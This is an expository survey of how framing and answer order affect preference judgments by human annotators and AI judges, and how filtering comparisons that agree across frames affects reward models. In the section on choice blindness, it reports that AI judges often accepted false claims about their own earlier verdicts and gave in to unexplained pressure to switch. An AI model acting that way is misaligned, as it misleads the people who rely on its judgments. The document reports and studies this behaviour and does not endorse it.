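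However, a choice from a smaller menu is sometimes better evidence. Bernheim and Rangel consider restricting the domain to pairs because people may process information more accurately when the decision is simple, although they warn that P* may then have cycles. If annotators pick a from {a, b, c} only because they stop reading before c, their choice from {a, c} deserves more weight. The developer then has a reason to exclude the choice made from the larger menu, but has to accept the cycle that remains.

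### Why choices deserve respect

Bernheim and Rangel (2007), in *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics*, base the definition of P* on the principle that it is better to give people what they would choose for themselves than what somebody else would choose for them. The definition doesn't mention preferences. On their reading, standard economics already works this way. Saying that someone prefers x to y means only that the person chooses x when offered the two, so an analyst can respect the choice without a theory of why the person made it.

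Bernheim adds that there may be no objective behind a person's choices. Someone who works through a checklist can choose consistently without pursuing one. Where objectives do exist, many different ones can again fit the same choices. Consider someone who repeatedly favors immediate rewards over later ones. Perhaps the person is patient, but temptation distorts their choices. Perhaps they are very impatient, and anxiety leads them to overrate the distant future. Or perhaps their choices result from bargaining between a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer within them. These three accounts can predict identical choices but have different implications for what is good for the person. P* gives the same ranking under all three because it depends only on the choices.

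Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to people's choices. The first is that people tend to be better off when they get what they would choose. If someone always chooses A over B, and nobody can reverse this without misleading, confusing or coercing them, then A is probably better for them. The second is that self-determination matters in itself, a view he associates with libertarian philosophers such as Robert Nozick.

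Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, disagree. They hold that welfare depends on mental preferences, meaning a person's attitudes towards the options, and that choices matter only as evidence of those attitudes. In one of their examples, a decision maker receives the files of two candidates in alphabetical order and takes the top one without reading either. An observer would wrongly conclude that the decision maker prefers that candidate. If the analyst also observes the choice with the files swapped, the choice reverses and P* leaves the candidates unranked.

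Their other example is harder to answer. A person has clear desires but, because of a mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses the option that satisfies them least. These choices are consistent across frames, so P* ranks all the options, but in exactly the wrong order. Varying the frame can't reveal this kind of mistake, because people make it under every frame.

Bernheim replies that this possibility would undermine any attempt to learn about welfare from choices, including attempts to infer hidden preferences. If analysts may assume that people choose what is worst for them, they can reverse any conclusion. He later gives the example of Norman, who never orders salad. An economist might theorize that Norman really prefers salad but avoids it out of habit. If Norman would not choose salad in any setting, Bernheim sees no basis for saying that he would be better off with it. Rubinstein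 and Salant imagine checking such a claim against an "ultimate happiness measure", but Bernheim doubts that anyone could build one. People decide for themselves what the points on a happiness scale mean, and someone held at gunpoint will report whatever the gunman demands.

Bernheim would still exclude choices that good evidence shows to be distorted, but this works only if some undistorted choices remain. Bernheim and Rangel concede that nearly every choice may be suspect for some people, such as those with severe dementia. In those cases, they would rely on substitutes, such as the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound.

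In his later work, Bernheim puts more weight on the purpose of a judgment. He thinks people probably weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and he calls "true preferences" a fiction. He still ranks choices above survey answers, because people choosing for themselves are trying to pick what benefits them, and a planner acting on their behalf is trying to do the same. A survey answer has a different purpose and depends on how the person understands the words. In his example, a party guest named Norma says wine would make her happier but takes soda because she has to drive home.

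Much preference data fits this justification poorly. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question receives neither and has little at stake, so the judgment is closer to a hypothetical choice. Bernheim notes that hypothetical choices correlate strongly with real ones but have systematic biases, probably because so little depends on them. His argument applies more directly to users who compare two answers to their own question and then use the one they pick.

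## How often judgments in preference data change with the frame

We can tell whether a comparison is agreed or disputed only if the same judge makes it at least twice, under different frames. Preference datasets seldom allow this. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Direct evidence about people therefore comes from two datasets that contain near-repeats and one experiment. Researchers know much more about AI judges, because it is easy to run an AI judge twice.

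### Repeated ratings from people

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for near-repeats, meaning similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical embeddings have a similarity of 1). They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of an annotator's score shifts.

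By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check on a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, the rate was about 55%.

These rates do not measure framing alone, because texts with similar embeddings can differ in meaning. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and a different answer may deserve a different score. One PluriHarms prompt is a question about how a school records and shares grades, and its match is about what personal details the school keeps. Annotators rated the second 22.7 points more harmful on average, which seems reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of their seven PluriHarms pairs differed in how harmful they were.

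In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt on different occasions. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator saw "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion to report, and another 14 as preferences that people construct on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the 44 cases do not show how common such conflicts are.

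The closest thing to a framing test is three PluriHarms pairs judged equivalent. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of the 281 rating pairs, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Ratings more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
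| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |

One annotator gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The average also fell by 15 points, so the change of wording tended to lower annotators' scores. The app prompts produced almost as many large gaps, but their averages are only 1.1 points apart, so the shifts mostly cancelled out. Annotators may have reacted to the wording in opposite ways, or their scores might have moved just as much if they had read the same prompt twice. We can't tell which from PluriHarms, because no annotator rated an identical prompt twice. A follow-up survey that varied the wording had only 15 participants, of whom about 13% shifted a score by 15 points or more.

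A change in a score also doesn't necessarily reverse a choice. If an annotator scores one answer 90 and another 40, the first stays ahead even if its score drops by 30 points. The share of inconsistent ratings is therefore not an estimate of the share of disputed comparisons.

### Consistent annotators and harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether less consistent annotators judge differently on average. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed a ratio for each annotator a and theme t:

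$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random set of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across random prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios rated content 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above the median. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so averaging over many annotators would not cancel it.

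However, this ratio compares scores for different prompts, not for one prompt under different frames. A theme can contain both mild and serious requests. An annotator who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who rates them all as very harmful, other things being equal. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore reflect how finely annotators distinguish between prompts rather than how stable their judgments are.

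The ratio still affects the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In simulations that drew five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 flipped when all five came from the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Because choosing either half changes some verdicts, a flip alone does not show that filtering corrected a mistake. Whether filtering would improve a trained reward model also remains open. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the ratio, so developers could not easily use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

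### Defending a choice one did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between chatbot replies. After four of these choices, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the chosen one and asked the participant to justify choosing it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

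That figure overstates how completely people adopted the swapped choice. Only 42 justifications (21%) drew on the content of the swapped reply. Another 69 described the reply the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". The page also showed a single reply without its original label, so people could check it only against their memory.

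The experiment casts doubt on asking annotators which of two conflicting judgments they stand by, since they may endorse whichever one the page presents as their own. It doesn't show that people would have chosen differently under another frame, because the swap came after the choice.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges. Each judge picked a reply and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had made the opposite choice. Nine judges accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. But each judge's earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had the judges give only a label at first, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

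Open pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition, the message correctly described the judge's choice but called the other reply much better and suggested reconsidering. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen judges with valid data. A user's opinion, like an earlier reviewer's score, could contain information about the replies, but this message gave no reason for the opinion.

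### Order effects in AI judges

Presentation order is the easiest frame to study in AI judges. Detecting a reversed judgment, which *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a "position flip", normally requires judging every pair in both orders.

Many studies instead report a judge's overall tilt towards one position. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had three models judge 27,734 pairs of replies in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the second reply 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 52.1%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judges' rates of picking one position were from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and cheap models generally had the largest tilts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from 50%.

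According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), position bias has "almost disappeared" from general-purpose language models released in 2026 but persists in eight typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge. *Reliability without Validity* reports slightly less favorable results for recent models. It expected three reasoning models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, to be within 5 points of an even split, but only Gemini was.

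The same model can favor different positions on different tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, it picked whichever summary came second in both orders 273 times, and whichever came first in both orders 27 times. A correction for order estimated on one task could therefore make judgments on another task worse.

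A judge with little overall preference for either position can still reverse many of its judgments when the answers are swapped. A judge that always picks the answer shown first on half of the pairs, and always the one shown second on the rest, has no overall preference but reverses on every pair. GPT-4.1-mini comes close to this pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that it had no significant overall preference for either position, yet order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions.

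Measured reversal rates depend partly on how researchers read the judge's verdict. A common shortcut uses only the probabilities of the first word or symbol the judge would write. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs on which judges did not begin with a verdict. The shortcut gave a reversal rate of 89.7% on these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judges wrote out their full response. Switching methods usually changed the judges' measured accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem.

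### Separating position from noise

A judge might reverse simply because its verdicts are unsteady. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, set a limit on how much of this noise can explain. Suppose a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p in each order, independently. It reverses if it picks that answer the first time and not the second, or the other way around:

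$$R_{\text{noise}} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The maximum of 50% occurs at p = 0.5, when the judge is tossing a coin. Averaging over pairs with different values of p can't exceed it either. Now suppose that a judge ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q. It reverses whenever it picks the same position twice:

$$R_{\text{position}} = q^2 + (1-q)^2 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

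Reversal rates above 50% therefore show that position affects some of the choices. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge answers to 194 prompts in both orders, and 55.4% of all pairs reversed. The table also gives the values of p and q that would produce each judge's rate if only one explanation applied.

| Judge | Pairs that reversed | p, if all noise | q, if all position |
|---|---|---|---|
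| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | Impossible | 0.88 |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | Impossible | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | 0.62 | Impossible |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | 0.70 | Impossible |

A judge with a reversal rate below 50% may still have position bias. Llama's and Qwen's rates could come from noise alone or from noise plus a milder position effect. The direction of the reversals helps distinguish these explanations. Under the noise model, a judge is as likely to pick the first position in both orders as the second, since both outcomes have probability p(1 − p). In the *BayesJudge* data, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the summary shown second in both orders 794 times and the one shown first in both orders only once. Noise alone can't plausibly produce that split, whatever the overall reversal rate.

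Another check is to run the judge twice with the answers in the same order. If noise alone caused the changes of verdict, they would be as common in these repeat runs as after a swap, so any excess after a swap comes from order. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) made a looser comparison of this kind. It had models decide legal cases, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Eight of the models showed a significant position bias. The study compared the changes in verdict with how consistently the same models decided cases without any arguments, and concluded that instability alone did not explain the changes.

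### Pairs that survive the swap

Pairs that pass the order check can still reflect other biases. *Who Judges Matters* mainly examines whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues give an answer 1 point if it wins in both orders and 0.5 if the verdict reverses. On this scale, answers scored 0.067 points higher with judges from their own family than with other judges. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the advantage rose to 0.211.

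Some of this rise is arithmetic. Each answer in a reversed pair gets 0.5, so these pairs contribute nothing to the advantage, and removing them raises the average. About 45% of pairs were consistent. If that share had been the same for every judge and every kind of pair, removing the reversed pairs would have raised the advantage to about 0.15. The rest of the rise reflects a change in the mix of pairs and judges, and Qwen contributes many more consistent pairs than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues therefore do not treat 0.211 as a corrected estimate. But the family preference remains after order effects are removed, and training only on order-consistent verdicts would pass it on to the reward model.

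### What this says about people

None of these reversal rates can stand in for the rate among human annotators. Even under the same procedure, the four judges in *Who Judges Matters* range from 42% to 79%. Wedgwood and colleagues took human choices from existing datasets and randomly assigned the labels "first" and "second" afterwards. They report that people preferred the second reply almost exactly 50% of the time, but random labeling would give a figure near 50% even if every annotator had picked the reply on the left, so the result isn't evidence that people have no position bias.

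People can choose by position. Wu cites an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason. The experiment shows that position can affect choices between identical options, but not how often order reverses a choice between two different answers. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Wu had the same people compare the same two answers in both orders. If somebody did, the 50% ceiling would apply to people as well.

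### From unstable labels to reward models

The order of the answers can affect an ordinary reward model only through its labels, but some newer reward models read both answers together, so order can also affect their judgments directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. On PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, RRM-7B's accuracy was 29.6% with the answers in one order and 75.8% in the other. The accuracy of their own model, Rubric-ARM, varied by only one point, which they attribute to shuffling the order of the answers during training.

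Shuffling is not always enough. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, examined a small evaluator that had learned from HH-RLHF pairs in random order. With the preferred reply always first, its accuracy was 94.9%, and with the replies swapped it fell to 19.2%. On 75.8% of pairs it picked the first reply both times. Kirin separated each score into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order. If s(x, y) is the evaluator's score in favor of x when x comes first, then

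$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(A,B) - s(B,A)], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[s(A,B) + s(B,A)]$$

The same calculation gives the bonus of 1.79 for coming first in the earlier example of answers A and B. The evaluator's content part alone was 64.7% accurate. With further training, the average order effect vanished and the content part's accuracy stayed about the same.

In the last experiment, Wu tested how reward models respond to wrong labels by reversing randomly chosen labels in HH-RLHF and training reward models of two sizes on the result. The average reward gap between the better and worse replies halved for the smaller model when 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger model when 33% were. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 points for the smaller model with 10% of labels reversed.

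Random reversals shrink a reward gap without changing its sign. If an answer wins 80% of the correct labels and 30% of all labels are then reversed at random, it still wins 62%. A framing effect can do more damage because it can change the sign, as it did for A and B when the mix of frames changed.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu compared reversing the 30% of labels with the largest reward gaps to reversing the 30% with the smallest. Relative to a model trained on the original labels, the smaller reward model changed its preference on 23% of test pairs when the large-gap labels were reversed and on 40% when the small-gap labels were. A fixed bonus for position is also most likely to reverse labels with small gaps. Wu's experiment only approximates this effect, because it reversed every small-gap label, whereas an order effect reverses only those where the better answer is in the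 less favored position.

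## Training only on comparisons that agree across frames

A developer who finds that judgments reverse with the frame can leave the disputed pairs out of the training data. This requires collecting each judgment under more than one frame. The finished reward model can still rank the excluded pairs, because it gives a score to every answer.

### The filtering procedure

1. Choose the admissible frames. Two orders of the answers and two equivalent wordings of the annotator's question combine into four frames.
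2. Show each pair to the same judge under all of them. People may remember an earlier verdict, so the developer should space out the repeats and mix them with other pairs.
3. Find the winner within each frame, either from a single label or from the majority of several.
4. Keep the pair if the same answer wins in every frame. Otherwise, set it aside as disputed.
5. Search the kept comparisons for cycles. If there is one, ask the judge to choose from all the answers in it, or drop its comparisons.
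6. Fit the reward model to what remains.

Labeling 10,000 pairs once in each of four frames takes 40,000 labels, enough to label 40,000 different pairs once. This is affordable with AI judges but expensive with people. Each added frame can only shrink the set of kept pairs. In *Who Judges Matters*, requiring agreement after swapping the order would alone have removed 55% of the pairs. The remaining pairs may also come disproportionately from certain annotators and topics.

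Step 5 should rarely remove much. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had AI judges compare solutions on one aspect at a time, such as logical soundness. Individual judges' preferences were transitive in 89% to 98% of triples of solutions. The judges could also express no preference, so some of the failures may involve ties rather than cycles.

### Other ways to treat a disputed pair

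There are other ways to handle a disputed pair besides dropping it. In the earlier example, annotators choose A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 20% of the time when it comes second. The table covers the case where each order has the same number of labels and no other comparisons affect A or B.

| Treatment | Share of labels favoring A | Fitted gap, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the labels | 55% | 0.20 |
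| Keep one majority verdict from each order | 50% | 0 |
| Record a tie | 50% | 0 |
| Pick a winner at random | 50% on average | 0 on average, over many such pairs |
| Drop the pair | No labels | Undetermined |

A tie usually counts as half a win for each answer. The Bradley-Terry loss on such a label is smallest when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tie moves the rewards closer together, whereas a dropped pair adds nothing to the loss.

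Picking a winner at random has the same average effect on training as a tie, but adds noise. Random picks make more sense when a system has to choose a winner, as in the knockout tournaments Guan and Du run between candidate solutions. Each judge compares the two solutions in both orders, and if its verdicts conflict, the algorithm assigns its vote at random.

For an ordinary reward model, which doesn't take the order of the answers as input, training on both orders just means averaging the labels. A judge that takes both answers as input together can learn from this training to ignore their order.

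Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, designed a reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, called EIS-GRPO. Their judge compares solutions to reasoning problems, one correct and one incorrect. For each pair it writes 32 judgments, 16 in each order. A correct verdict earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, plus a small bonus or penalty for formatting. The algorithm then makes judgments more or less likely according to their "advantage", which compares each reward with two averages:

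$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{both orders}}}{\sigma_{\text{both orders}}} + \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{same order}}}{\sigma_{\text{same order}}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose the judge formats all its judgments correctly but is right in 14 of 16 in one order and only 4 of 16 in the other. A correct verdict then has an advantage of 1.26 in the first order and 2.61 in the second, so training reinforces correct verdicts more strongly in the order where the judge is less accurate.

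The next table compares this method with two simpler ones on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Training method | Correct in both orders | Same answer chosen in both orders | Accuracy when the choices agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting judge) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 71% |
| One order per pair, balanced overall | 52.0% | 73.4% | 71% |
| Both orders of every pair, as separate examples | 51.7% | 77.7% | 67% |
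| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 70% |

EIS-GRPO made the judge much more consistent, but its consistent verdicts were no more accurate than before. On a second benchmark, the accuracy of consistent verdicts went from 55% to 56%. A developer who used the trained judge to label pairs for an agreement filter would keep more pairs, but about the same share of them would be mislabeled.

The method also requires knowing which answer is correct, and developers often don't know this when they collect preferences. If they rewarded agreement across frames instead, a judge could get the maximum reward by always picking the longer answer.

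### How much noise the filter removes

Suppose there is a better answer in each pair and a judge picks it with probability p, independently in each of k frames. The judge agrees with itself either by being right every time or by being wrong every time:

$$\text{share kept} = p^k + (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{accuracy of kept pairs} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time in each of two frames, with independent errors. The two verdicts agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the pairs, and 0.49/0.58 = 84% of those shared verdicts are right.

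| Frames | Pairs kept, judge right 70% of the time | Accuracy of kept pairs | Pairs kept, judge tossing a coin | Accuracy of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 93% | 25% | 50% |

The coin-tosser passes two frames half the time, so passing is weak evidence that a judge has any opinion about the pair.

With three frames, 93% of the labels the filter keeps are correct, but it discards 63 of every 100 pairs. The remaining pairs have 34 correct labels and 3 wrong ones, whereas taking the majority of the same three verdicts would give 78 correct labels and 22 wrong ones. If noise were the only problem, the majority vote might well be the better choice, because reward models tolerate random errors fairly well. There would also be no reason to vary the frame, since asking three times in the same frame would produce the same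 figures.

Frames matter when the errors are systematic, as with someone who always picks the first answer. To avoid mistaking noise for a framing effect, a developer can collect several labels per frame and use the majority. With the 70% judge and five labels in each of two frames, or ten per pair, the developer would keep 73% of pairs, with 96% accuracy.

These gains depend on the judge's errors being independent across frames. If the judge makes the same mistakes in every frame, the filter keeps every pair and accuracy stays at 70%. If half of the second verdicts are copied from the first and the rest are independent, filtering on two frames keeps 79% of pairs but raises accuracy only to 75%.

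Real judges' errors in the two orders are not fully independent. The starting judge in *J4R* was right about 65% of the time, averaged over the two orders. The formula predicts that it would choose the same answer in both orders on 54% of pairs and be right on 77% of those. It actually chose the same answer on 69% of pairs and was right on 71% of those. This is partly because pairs differ in difficulty, and a judge will get some of them wrong in either order.

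Repeating a question has the same weakness. In one of Guan and Du's experiments, GPT-5-mini chose among eight solutions to each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. A tournament with one general comparison per match led to the right answer on 66.7% of problems, and taking the majority of five such comparisons raised this only to 69.3%. Using five judges that each compared a different aspect of the solutions raised it to 82.7%. Guan and Du attribute the difference to errors that repeated general judgments share. However, the five judges used different criteria rather than different frames, so this doesn't show that rewording a question would work as well.

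Filtering also changes the scale of the rewards. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a single verdict is right, p/(1 − p), equal e raised to the reward gap. If the frames have no effect and the noise is independent, the odds that a kept verdict is right are the k-th power of those odds, so a model trained on the kept pairs learns gaps k times as large. This has the same effect on the chatbot as multiplying β, the strength of the last training stage, by k. A developer who compares filtered with unfiltered data at the same β is therefore also comparing two different strengths of training.

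### Two filters that researchers have tested

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) applies a consistency filter to an AI judge that compares computer programs. The system writes a list of criteria for each task and compares the two programs on each one. It then repeats each comparison with the programs in the opposite order and discards the criteria on which the verdict changes. A final judge reads the remaining verdicts and makes an overall choice.

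Before filtering, the program shown first won 44.4% of these comparisons and the second won 31.5%, with the rest tied or undecided. After filtering, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. The filter removes nearly all the tilt toward the first program, but this is little evidence of accuracy. The filter would keep the same verdicts if every pair had started in the opposite order, so the remaining verdicts cannot show a general preference for one position. Agreement with people's choices is the better test, and it rose from 63.6% to 64.6% when Li and colleagues added the filter.

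Li and colleagues report that their filter removed 25,464 verdicts, or about 34%, but the total fell from 75,177 to 55,511, a drop of 19,666, or 26%. They do not explain the difference. Their filter also selects evidence for a judge that has already been trained, so it doesn't show what happens when a reward model learns only from comparisons that agree across frames.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, filter training data by the size of the reward gap rather than by agreement across frames. They train an initial reward model on all the pairs, use it to compute the gap for each, and train a second model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They reason that a single win-or-loss label misrepresents a pair on which annotators would split 60–40 more than one on which they would split 95–5.

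They trained three chatbots on the filtered data, and GPT-4 judged how often each chatbot's answers beat the preferred answers in the original dataset.

| Base model | Win rate, all pairs | Best win rate, filtered pairs | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 75.0% | 50% |

These figures somewhat overstate the filter's benefit because they use the best of several cutoffs for each model. Still, training on the filtered data generally worked better than training on random samples of the same size. Performance tended to fall when Lin and colleagues kept less than half the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. An agreement filter could have the same effect, since close comparisons reverse most easily across frames and so are the most likely to be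 removed.

A pair can have a large fitted gap even when the frames disagree about the winner. If 90% of the labels for A and B come from frame 1, the gap is 1.59, which is above the average in the datasets Lin and colleagues used. Their filter would probably keep the pair, with A as the winner, even though B wins in frame 2. If one answer instead wins 60% of the labels in both frames, the frames agree by majority vote, but the gap is only 0.41, so the filter would probably discard the pair. The two criteria overlap when every pair has the same small position bonus, because swapping the answers' positions then doesn't reverse a large gap.

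Lin and colleagues tested their measure by having GPT-4 label 512 pairs twelve times each. All twelve labels matched for more than half of the pairs in the top fifth by reward gap, and for fewer than 40% in the bottom fifth. Judgments were therefore more repeatable when the reward gap was large, but the test didn't measure how often they would stay the same under a different frame.

### Whether the reward respects the agreed comparisons

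Agreed comparisons need protection because a reward model fitted to all the data can reverse them, even though all of their labels favor the same answer.

Suppose frame 1 ranks three answers F, D, E from best to worst, and frame 2 ranks them D, E, F. Both frames put D above E. The developer collects labels with a different mix of frames for each pair:

| Pair | Labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 50, from either frame | D wins all 50 |
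| D and F | 90 from frame 1, 10 from frame 2 | F wins 90 |
| E and F | 10 from frame 1, 90 from frame 2 | E wins 90 |

The Bradley-Terry fit puts E above D by 0.61, although D won every direct comparison with E. The frames alone caused D to lose most of its comparisons with F and E to win most of its own. If the developer filters out the disputed comparisons with F, only the 50 labels for D over E remain, so a new fit would put D above E.

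Using the same mix of frames for every pair also prevents this reversal, as long as the model can give each answer whatever reward fits best. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the fitted rewards, which then rank answers by their Borda counts. If each frame has a fixed ranking and D is above E in all of them, D also beats each of the other answers at least as often as E does, so its Borda count is higher.

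In practice, training can't set each reward independently, because a reward model computes all of them from the same parameters. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is enough to break the guarantee. They studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's numerical features, with the same weights for every answer. They showed that such a model can give the higher of two rewards to the answer that every annotator considers worse. Their theorem is about several annotators, but it applies equally to one person whose choices in each frame follow a different linear reward.

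Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) restate the counterexample with explicit coordinates in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In the version below, a higher sum of two features is better under frame 1, and less of the first feature is better under frame 2. M′ is a near-copy of M.

| Answer | Features | Value in frame 1 | Value in frame 2 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
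| L | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| M | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The frames rank K, L and M in opposite orders. If two thirds of the labels come from frame 1, the best linear fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero. Both frames rank M′ above M, but the fitted reward ranks M′ below M. M and M′ are so similar that misranking them adds almost nothing to the loss, so the disputed pairs determine the weights. The full construction also adds near-copies of K and L to keep the fit stable.

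More flexible models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and transformers. For each model size, they construct a set of answers on which the model fails. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, or 8 for degree 2. The proofs establish that reversals are possible, but not how common they are in real preference data.

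Hollender and Kraiczy also propose a remedy that keeps the conflicting labels. If the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and all have the same length, a linear fit respects every unanimous preference. The remedy fails if the lengths vary, even if the directions are covered evenly. Real data would need reweighting or new comparisons to come close to meeting both conditions.

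Training only on comparisons that agree across frames removes the conflict between frames. If the choices in each frame follow a reward that the model can represent, each of those rewards ranks every remaining comparison correctly. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−g)) to the training loss, where g is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Multiplying a reward that ranks every comparison correctly by a large enough number makes the total loss as small as we like. A comparison that the model reverses adds more than log 2 (about 0.69), so once the total loss is below log 2, the model ranks every remaining comparison correctly.

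This guarantee is hard to reach in practice. With 10,000 comparisons, the average loss would have to be below 0.00007, and developers usually stop training long before that. They also often penalize large parameters, which limits how far the gaps can grow.

Hollender and Kraiczy use a single voter to show that such a limit on the model's weights can reverse a preference on its own. Suppose an annotator gives the first feature half as much weight as the second, and compares X = (1, 0), Y = (−0.1, 0.1) and Z = (0, 0). The annotator values them at 0.5, 0.05 and 0, so the true ranking is X, Y, Z. If the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, the best fit is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives Y a reward of −0.094 and puts it below Z. Two of the three comparisons involve X, so the model puts almost all its weight on the first feature to make X win by a large margin. The fit ranks Y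 above Z only if the weight vector can be longer than about 4.3. Filtering can't prevent this reversal because it involves no disagreement. A developer can detect it after training by counting how many of the kept comparisons the reward model reverses.

### A single reward still ranks the disputed pairs

Even a reward model that gets every agreed comparison right does not preserve the incomplete ranking, because its numbers rank the disputed pairs too.

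In the example with K, L and M, suppose the filter keeps only the comparison of M′ with M. Training a linear model from zero weights then moves both weights in the direction of the difference between the two answers, (−1, 2). With those weights, L gets a reward of 1 and K and M both get 0, so L comes first, although frame 1 puts K first and frame 2 puts M′ first. L's high score is a by-product of how M′ happens to differ from M, because no comparison in the training data involves L. The score is therefore not evidence that L is a sensible compromise, even though L lies between K and M in both frames.

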